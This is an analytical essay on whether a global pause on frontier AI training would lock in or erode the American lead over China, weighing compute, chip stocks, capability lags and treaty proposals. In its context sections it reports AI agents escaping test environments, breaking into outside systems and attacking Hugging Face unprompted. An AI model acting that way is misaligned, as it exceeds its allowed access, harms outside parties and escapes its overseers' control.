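# Whether a global pause on frontier AI would lock in or erode the American lead

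## What a frontier pause would freeze and what the American lead consists of

A frontier pause is an agreed halt to training artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable than the best existing ones, which the industry calls frontier models. US companies build most frontier models, and their nearest rivals are in China.

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to that end. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed something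 milder, a slower pace, as Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

Many American officials say that a pause would give away the American lead, while Chinese critics complain that it would keep China in second place. These claims conflict if they refer to the same measure of the lead, but they may refer to different ones. The lead can mean the number of months by which Chinese models trail, the speed at which each country's laboratories do research, or the stock of AI chips each country has. A pause can shrink one of these without changing another.

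### Compute, efficiency and the difference between a pause and pacing

To train a model, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would need about two years for 10^24.

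The other ingredient is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that, as methods improve, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after two years of undisturbed research, a model trained within a 10^24 FLOP limit could match one that takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

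The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, it took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 145 on Epoch's index of capabilities, against 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Better training data probably accounts for some of that gain, but a limit on compute alone still slows progress without stopping it.

Pacing means running frontier development below full speed without stopping it. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of capping the compute that laboratories spend on research while they keep deploying AI. A follower that keeps going gains on a stopped leader by its whole speed, but on a slowed leader only by the difference between their speeds.

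### The lead in months

Newspapers usually report the capability lag, or how many months ago the leader first had models as good as the follower's are now. Evaluators estimate it by combining each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, then finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. The average only includes models released through December 2025, so it is a better measure of the past three years than of the present.

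The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing. A statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model that the Beijing company released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

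These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. Strong models now all score near the top of the older public tests, and a developer can prepare for a test it has seen, so a lag calculated mainly from such tests will be too short.

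Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent difference in scores between the top American and Chinese models. The gap is small, but we can't tell how many months it represents without knowing how fast the top score is rising.

Converting index points into months is imprecise even when the rate of progress is known. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download, an area where Chinese companies are strong) have trailed closed models by 8 index points, or four months, since January 2026. But Epoch AI's long-run trend for the frontier is 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would be about seven months. The two estimates differ because the frontier moves unevenly. If the leaders have just jumped ahead, a follower can be 8 points behind and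 still match what they had four months ago.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, cast doubt on all of these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government evaluators, placed K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

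As of mid-2026, the American lead is roughly four to eight months, and probably nearer eight on tasks that developers cannot prepare their models for. The comparisons behind this estimate mostly cover released models, so they can miss stronger models that a laboratory has not released.

A lead measured in months grows during a pause even if neither country's models improve. Suppose the follower is six months behind and both countries stop completely for a year. At the end, the follower's models match what the leader had eighteen months earlier, so the measured lag has tripled. During a pause, it makes more sense to track the capability gap itself or the time the follower would need to close it.

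### The lead in research speed

Two laboratories with equally good models may still improve them at different rates. The rate depends partly on staff and ideas, and partly on chips, which run both the experiments and the AI models that now do part of the research.

In October 2026, Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The two figures fit a rule of thumb that research speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9).

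This is the least certain of the three estimates, because nobody measures research speed directly. It is also unclear how much of the advantage remains in practice. If two laboratories started level and one worked 1.9 times as fast, the faster one would be nearly six months ahead after one year and nearly a year ahead after two. The gap Epoch AI measures has instead risen and fallen since 2023, never exceeding fourteen months. Either the speed advantage is recent, or Chinese laboratories make up much of the difference by learning from American work.

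### The lead in chips

The third lead is the compute advantage, the ratio between the two countries' stocks of AI chips, weighted by performance. Parrack puts it at about 9 to 1 for October 2026. Companies use these chips for research and training, and for deployment, which means running finished models for customers, businesses or armed forces. If the two countries' models were equally capable, the country with nine times the chips could run about nine times as many AI workers. This is central to Forethought's argument that the United States has room to slow down.

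Older estimates give smaller ratios. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1.

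Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The CSIS figure counts chips regardless of their speed. China's 4.6 million consist of about 2.7 million Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, mostly the H20 and B20 models, and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS notes that the American chips perform better, so the gap in compute is wider than the gap in numbers. The average American chip would have to do about three times the work of the average Chinese one to turn a 3 to 1 lead in numbers into a 9 to 1 lead in compute. That is plausible, though the estimates are also ten months apart and both stocks have grown since. The tally overstates the American lead because it leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

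The size of the American lead depends just as much on whether countries or companies are compared. A national total combines chips that belong to competing companies, and no American laboratory can train a model on all of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, as much as all of China, while OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The gap would narrow if Beijing pooled most of China's chips in one national project. In the group's scenario, such a project holds 10 percent of world compute in 2027 and the leading American company holds 15 to 20 percent, a ratio of 2 to 1 or less, compared with 5 to 1 between the two countries.

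CSIS similarly argues that concentrated compute is what counts, and that China already had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Parrack's ratios of 9 to 1 for the two countries and 3.5 to 1 for two laboratories are consistent because the first compares total compute and the second compares compute concentrated in a single laboratory. The laboratory ratio is the relevant one for judging who will train the best model next, while the national ratio is better for judging how much AI each country can deploy.

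### What "freezing at current scales" could mean

Proposals often define a pause as holding AI at its current scale. Most of what the two countries disagree about depends on how that ambiguous phrase is read. Suppose the leader trains its largest models with 9 units of compute and the follower with 1.

| Rule | Leader may use | Follower may use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 throughout |
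| Proportional cut by two thirds | 3 | 1/3 | 9 to 1 throughout |
| Common ceiling at 9 | 9 | up to 9 | 9 to 1 at first, then falling to 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling at 3 | 3 | up to 3 | 3 to 1 at first, then falling to 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 at once |

Under a freeze in place, each party may not exceed its own current scale. Chinese critics fear this because it turns a temporary shortage of compute into a treaty obligation. A common ceiling sets one absolute limit for everybody. Americans fear that if negotiators put it at the leader's level, the leader will stand still while the follower grows, catching up after a little over three doublings. Both rules "freeze AI at current scales", and on the day of signing the training runs would look the same under either.

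If the ceiling is high, how fast the follower approaches it depends on whether it can get the chips, and therefore on American export rules. Setting the ceiling at the follower's level would remove that dependence but require an immediate ninefold cut by the leader.

The table covers only the largest training run each side may carry out, not the chips each side holds. With a common ceiling at 1, a leader that still has nine times the chips could do nine permitted runs at once, test many more ideas at small scale and serve nine times as many users. It would lose its advantage in model size but keep much of its advantage in research speed and all of its advantage in deployment, unless the agreement also restricted those. The side with better methods also gets more out of each unit of compute, so equal compute does not guarantee equal models.

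### Where the actual proposals fall

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would set the same low limit on training compute for all parties, in a halt that could last for decades. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. It also bans further training of existing models if it uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Within 120 days, the parties would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Because efficiency gains would erode the compute limits, the draft also restricts research into more capable general models and allows only approved techniques in monitored runs.

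In the example's terms, the MIRI ceiling is below 1. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which it labels speculative, are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. To comply, the American company would have to cut its largest run by a factor of 500 and the Chinese company by a factor of 15.

Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The plan would give up the American ability to train larger models than China, but for models already in use it works more like a freeze. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and the draft lets people go on running them. An American company could therefore keep serving its strongest existing model, while a Chinese rival could not lawfully train an equal unless it found a way to do so within the compute limit, though it might obtain the model itself.

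Plan A, the year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes nearly the opposite approach to the lead. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, when they announced it in July 2026. In their account, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would.

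Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the plan would work. Both governments trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them into data centres that the other side may audit. They then cap the capabilities of AI models and raise the cap in step. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend the years to 2040 on making more powerful systems safe.

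This is a common ceiling defined by capability instead of compute, and the pause comes only after the two countries are equally capable, so there is no capability lag left to freeze. The same essay says one reason for China to accept is that it is behind, so an "enforced tie" would be in its favour. Plan A is less strict about chips. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends growing the supply of compute under a working agreement, with precautions in case it breaks down. An American advantage in chips could therefore outlast the lead in models.

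The third proposal is a form of pacing that companies could begin without a treaty. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from making models more capable. The restricted category includes training, experiments, data generation and the AI models that staff use for those jobs. In their example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its compute for these purposes, and the rest goes mostly to customers, with smaller shares for safeguards, safety research and idle machines. They estimate that capping the restricted share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and the delay probably insufficient,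 and would use the year to put something like Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research works like a proportional cut. If both countries adopt a 15 percent cap, the American 9 units fall to 1.35 for capabilities research and the Chinese 1 unit falls to 0.15, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1. If only American companies adopt it and Chinese companies keep using 64 percent, the national ratio in capabilities research falls to about 2 to 1. Under the same one-sided cap, an American laboratory that starts with Parrack's 3.5 to 1 lead would end up with about four fifths of its Chinese rival's research compute.

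## The case that a freeze preserves the American lead

Some American supporters of an AI slowdown believe that limits on development would keep the United States ahead, and they see this as a reason for Washington to accept them. Chinese critics expect the same result, which they see as a reason for China to refuse. Both groups made their case most fully in the weeks after Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12, 2026, calling for slower progress at the frontier.

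### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

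His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
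3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that it need not sacrifice the American lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December he was willing to support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China.

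*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures, if the government carried them out well, to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

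In Amodei's reasoning, slowing down at home depends on holding China back. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but the measured lead in mid-2026 was roughly four to eight months. By his rule, American companies acting alone could not slow down for as long as he wants. They would need either a wider lead, which the chip controls are meant to provide, or an agreement with Beijing.

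### Beijing's reply

Beijing's official response to the essay was fairly mild. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 14 that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

China's commerce ministry made a harsher charge, that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan presents this as a response to Amodei, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates it to September 9, three days before Amodei's essay. The ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Its spokesperson also accused Washington of seeking a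 "computing power monopoly", threatened countermeasures, and said China was willing to hold talks on AI as an equal.

*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the editors of the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" and to shut it out of global AI governance. The editors added that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

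The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) presents three Chinese experts' criticisms of Amodei's essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, thought the essay contradicted itself because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that restrictions on China protect Anthropic's commercial position, since Chinese open-source models compete with its closed ones on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains policy influence and a higher valuation when people see its product as decisive for national security.

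In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, suspects that companies struggling to keep a lead would like their rivals to slow down. Ma also predicts that no company would really slow itself down.

The commercial motives are plausible, but they don't settle whether a limit would preserve the American lead, because Anthropic could profit from a policy whether or not it harms China. Ma's prediction undercuts the idea of a lock-in, since a limit can't freeze the lead if nobody slows down. It makes more sense as a worry that China would keep to a limit while American companies secretly ignored it.

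### How a limit could make a temporary ranking permanent

These complaints imply a stronger argument, though none of the critics sets it out in full. It begins with the claim that the present ranking is temporary. Qi notes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of various benchmark rankings since early 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The evaluators put it at four to eight months, but even then a single good year could put a Chinese company in front.

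A freeze in place would make China's lag in scale a legal obligation. Today a Chinese company that wants to train a model as large as the largest American one needs only the chips and the money. It can buy chips, wait for Huawei to make better ones, or find methods that need fewer. Under the freeze, training that model would break a treaty however many chips the company had. China could end the obligation only with American consent or by withdrawing from the treaty.

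A freeze would also require China to give up its chance to overtake the United States, whereas the United States would forgo a larger lead but keep the best models in existence, along with the customers and military uses that come with them. If Amodei is right that the next three to five years matter most, a freeze during those years would deprive China of that chance when it is most valuable, and a promise to reopen the question later would do little to make up for the loss.

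If export controls on chips stayed in force during a freeze, China could not use the time to prepare on equal terms, and the United States would probably have more chips when the freeze ended. In November Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to frontier compute.

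Together, these points make a good case against a freeze in place. They explain why Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently second. They also resemble China's complaint about the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which China denounced a year before testing its first bomb.

These arguments have much less force against what Amodei actually proposed. His first two steps bind only companies in democratic countries, and by themselves would let China gain ground. The chip controls would widen the gap, but he wants those whether or not anyone slows down. The arguments also don't work against a common ceiling, which would give Chinese and American companies the same legal right to train up to the limit. Chinese negotiators could therefore accept the reasoning in full and still sign a treaty that set one limit for everyone.

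### Chinese views in favour of caution

Some of the same people take the dangers seriously. Liu Shaoshan, who doubts Amodei's motives, also told the Global Times that long-term risks deserve attention. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, had recently called for the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks.

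*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) presents the view of Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek. He works on kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. In a blog post that went viral in September 2026, he wrote that refusing to help would achieve nothing, since other companies' models would advance anyway and end his career in the same way, so he has joined what he calls a "cruel arms race".

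This is close to the standard argument for a mutual limit, which is that each participant would prefer a slower race but gains nothing by slowing down alone. Liu Shengyu doesn't draw that conclusion. He distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, especially the idea of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, and wants the strongest models to be cheap and open to everyone. A treaty that left American companies ahead would produce the outcome he fears most. Concern about the risks is real in China, but neither he nor the officials endorsed a cap on frontier training.

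### The American reassurance

American supporters of pacing want to persuade Washington that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Hal Brands, a foreign-policy scholar, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that the country must also seriously pursue matching restraint from Beijing. Parrack, writing for Forethought, makes a more ambitious argument, because much of it is meant to hold even if China does not slow down.

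The central claim of this argument is that the lasting American advantage is in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a version of this point. It argued that China could match individual American models because training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's compute. But it put the American share of total compute capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, which gave American companies far more compute for experiments and for serving users. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divided the race into compute, models and applications, and found that the American advantage in compute was about tenfold and growing.

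Parrack first questions whether pacing would slow the United States much at all. OpenAI has already lost weeks to months by racing, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. It has also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its misaligned agents may have affected them. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the United States might lose little speed overall. This is possible, but most of the evidence comes from one company, and some of those failures might have happened at a slower pace too.

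Parrack also doubts that protecting the lead in models should take priority over everything else. China could close most of the gap very quickly by distilling American models, stealing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copying research secrets. American laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security, so giving up a few months of the lead might protect the rest.

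A leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and research about 1.9 times as fast, could give up some speed and still keep up. The table assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a rule that fits Parrack's figures. It sets the Chinese laboratory's research compute at 1 and starts both laboratories at the same level.

| American research compute | Share of its full-speed amount | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory | Lead after one year |
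|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 percent | equal | none |
| 2 | 57 percent | 1.4 times | about 3.5 months |
| 3.5 | 100 percent | 1.9 times | nearly 6 months |

The middle row corresponds to an option Parrack suggests, which is to use twice as much compute for research as China does, let the lead grow slowly, and use the rest of the compute for safety and security. The first row gives a rough limit on how far a laboratory can slow down alone. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research. An American laboratory with the compute advantage Parrack describes could cut that share to about 18 percent before a Chinese rival that stayed at 64 percent drew level in research compute.

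All of this assumes that American and Chinese laboratories do separate research. If a Chinese laboratory can copy half of what an American one discovers, it progresses faster than its chips would suggest, and the United States has less room to slow down. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that when American companies slow down, Chinese companies slow down as well, because they have weaker models to distil and weaker methods to steal.

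Finally, Parrack thinks the United States would stay ahead in deployment even if it lost its entire lead in models. If the two countries' models were equally capable, a ninefold advantage in AI workers would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. The ratio could be even higher. If China has 1 unit of chips and puts half into research, it has 0.5 left for deployment. The United States, with 9 units, can match that research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. Rival American laboratories would duplicate some of the research, but even if four of them used 0.5 each, the country would have 14 times as much compute for deployment as China.

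The value of having nine or seventeen times as many AI workers is harder to estimate. Bauschard observes that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and that China could have AI at work in more factories and hospitals while the United States has the better model. Having more AI workers also helps less when the models are unequal. A Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways no American system could detect would be dangerous even if the Americans had far more copies of theirs. Parrack's claim is therefore stronger as a claim about computing capacity than as a forecast of economic or military power.

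An overwhelming lead has dangers too. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics analysis, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became permanent. Beijing is therefore likely to grow more alarmed as Washington becomes more confident that its lead is secure.

### How the chip advantage could fail

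Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail. China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Export controls might fail during the slowdown. Or the United States might accidentally slow down too much and fall behind.

If China pooled its compute, the American advantage in research speed would shrink most. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a single Chinese project, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. Even at 2 to 1, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times in Parrack's estimate. Parrack expects each American laboratory to be able to match Chinese research with a small fraction of its compute, even if China devotes half of its national stock to research. On the scenario's figures, the leading company would need a quarter to a third of its chips. It could spare that many, but the fraction is not small,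 and a smaller laboratory would need a larger one. Pooling would not change the ratio of total American to Chinese compute, so the American advantage in deployment would remain.

A failure of export controls is more serious because it would damage both advantages. If China's stock of chips tripled relative to America's and its laboratories gained in proportion, the national ratio would fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the ratio between laboratories from 3.5:1 to about 1.2:1. By the square-root rule, the American laboratory would then do research only about 8 percent faster than the Chinese one. This would hurt the United States even if it had never slowed down, since pacing does not by itself give China more chips. But if the United States had already used up its lead in models to do safety work, it would have little advantage left.

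Spare compute could help the United States recover if it lost the lead by accident. An American laboratory that found itself six months behind could return to full speed and, at 1.9 times its rival's pace, catch up in about seven months. That calculation is probably optimistic. The 1.9 figure applies when the models are equally capable, and a rival with better models would also have better AI researchers. If AI were by then speeding up its own development, seven months might be too long. The Americans might also be late to notice that they had fallen behind, because estimates of the current gap differ by several months. An option like the middle row of the table, with twice China's research compute, leaves more room for such mistakes than slowing to exactly China's pace, which leaves no margin.

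### Whether a cap on training runs fixes the ranking

Both camps assume that the country now ahead would stay ahead. A cap on the size of training runs does not guarantee this, because a model's quality depends on more than the size of the run.

Training compute and capability have so far been only loosely connected. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 33 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Anthropic attributes the small gap to the talent of Chinese labs, their skill at finding loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would leave all three in place.

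A freeze in place would therefore probably narrow the gap, but it is less clear that China would overtake the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China builds on its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. Copying can bring a follower close to a leader that has stopped, but to go further the follower must make its own discoveries. With a ninth of the training compute, China would need methods about nine times as efficient as the leader's. At the historical rate of improvement, threefold a year, that is a two-year lead in methods. The United States, with more chips for experiments, would also be looking for better methods unless the treaty stopped it.

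So a freeze in place would tend to keep the United States ahead but narrow its lead. A common ceiling would not by itself keep it ahead in models, since both countries could eventually train at the same scale and the one with better methods would lead. The United States might still come first, but because of its research rather than a treaty that reserved larger training runs for it.

The lead in chips is different, because a cap on training runs takes no chips away from anyone. Parrack expects this advantage to last, and it is the one the commerce ministry had in mind when it complained of a computing power monopoly. A common ceiling would remove China's objection to being legally second in model size, but China would still have only about a ninth as many AI workers as the United States. Beijing could therefore reasonably consider equal training limits unfair on their own and ask for access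 to chips as well.

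## The case that a pause lets China catch up

Many American officials and analysts believe the United States would lose its lead under a pause. Several made this argument in September 2026, when AI company leaders were asking for a slowdown, but they rarely said whether they meant an American pause or a global one. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because China has fewer ways to catch up if it also pauses.

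### What Johnson and Bessent said

The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on CNN that he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). His reason was that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would make the country "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

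Johnson was talking about a halt that Congress would impose on American companies. He rejected a transnational regulator, though he expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to make commitments to each other and was open to independent auditors. In these remarks, he did not discuss a treaty under which China would stop too.

He also said that companies should slow down if they want to. That is hard to reconcile with his warning, since a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would shrink the country's lead as much as a compulsory one. He may think that companies can speed up again faster than Congress can repeal a law. That would be a good reason to prefer voluntary restraint, but it would still reduce the lead.

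In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He was answering a question about local opposition to data centres. His comment shows how much he values the lead, but not what he thinks a pause would do to it.

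At the same event, Bessent credited the American lead to technology, chips, capital and a start-up culture that built up over time, according to a Chinese-language account, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026). His example was Anthropic, which grew from a handful of engineers during the pandemic into a company that might be worth $2 trillion. If he is right, much of the American advantage would survive a short pause, because the chips, the money and the companies would still be there. A long pause could do more damage, since investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres.

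### The longer argument

Prasad and Welch make a fuller case in *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The essay responds to a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its main distinction is between races with a finish line and races without one. In a marathon, which has a finish line, it doesn't matter who led at the halfway point. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War had none. Either country could respond to the other's new battleships by building more, and each cared about its relative strength at every moment.

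Prasad and Welch think AI is a race in which even a temporary loss of the lead would be dangerous. If Chinese leaders saw that China had caught up but did not expect this to last, they might attack Taiwan while they had the chance. Prasad and Welch borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" for this now-or-never pressure. They also argue that the side with the bigger economy usually wins large wars, and that AI could make China's economy grow much faster than America's.

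Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse, so the example supports concern about an overwhelming American lead as well as concern about losing one. Prasad and Welch also allow for an exception if fears about existential safety become overwhelming, and many supporters of a slowdown would say that this has now happened.

### Which premises survive if everyone stops

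Between them, the officials and analysts rely on four claims. The table separates a halt by American companies alone from a global one.

| Claim | If only American companies stop | If China stops too |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is only months | China needs little time to draw level | There is little margin if China cheats |
| The lead exists because American companies keep moving | True, and China keeps improving while they stand still | Mostly beside the point, since neither side trains stronger models |
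| China can copy what already exists | True | True, unless the agreement also restricts copying |
| An open society would comply more fully than a closed one | Irrelevant, because China has promised nothing | Central, because secret training could go unanswered |

The evaluators estimate the lead at four to eight months, which supports the claim that it is short. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. If American companies paused and China did not, the lead in models might not last a year.

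The claim that American companies must keep moving is much weaker under a global halt, because China would also stop training stronger models. China could still gain by finding better methods within whatever limit the agreement set, but that route is slower and less certain than the one Johnson has in mind, in which only American companies pause.

Copying is a bigger problem, and in one respect a pause makes it worse. While the race continues, a stolen American model is out of date within months. During a pause, it would stay at the frontier until the pause ended, so a single theft could let China catch up without any training.

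Doubts about Chinese compliance matter only if China has signed an agreement. Outsiders can see much less of what happens in a Chinese data centre than in an American laboratory, where employees talk to reporters, and where courts and Congress can demand documents. Amodei thinks it very unlikely that Beijing would comply, according to a Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *美中AI競賽白熱化！Anthropic執行長喊話全球暫停開發 唯開出1前提* (2026). Some Chinese commentators worry that American companies would not really slow down.

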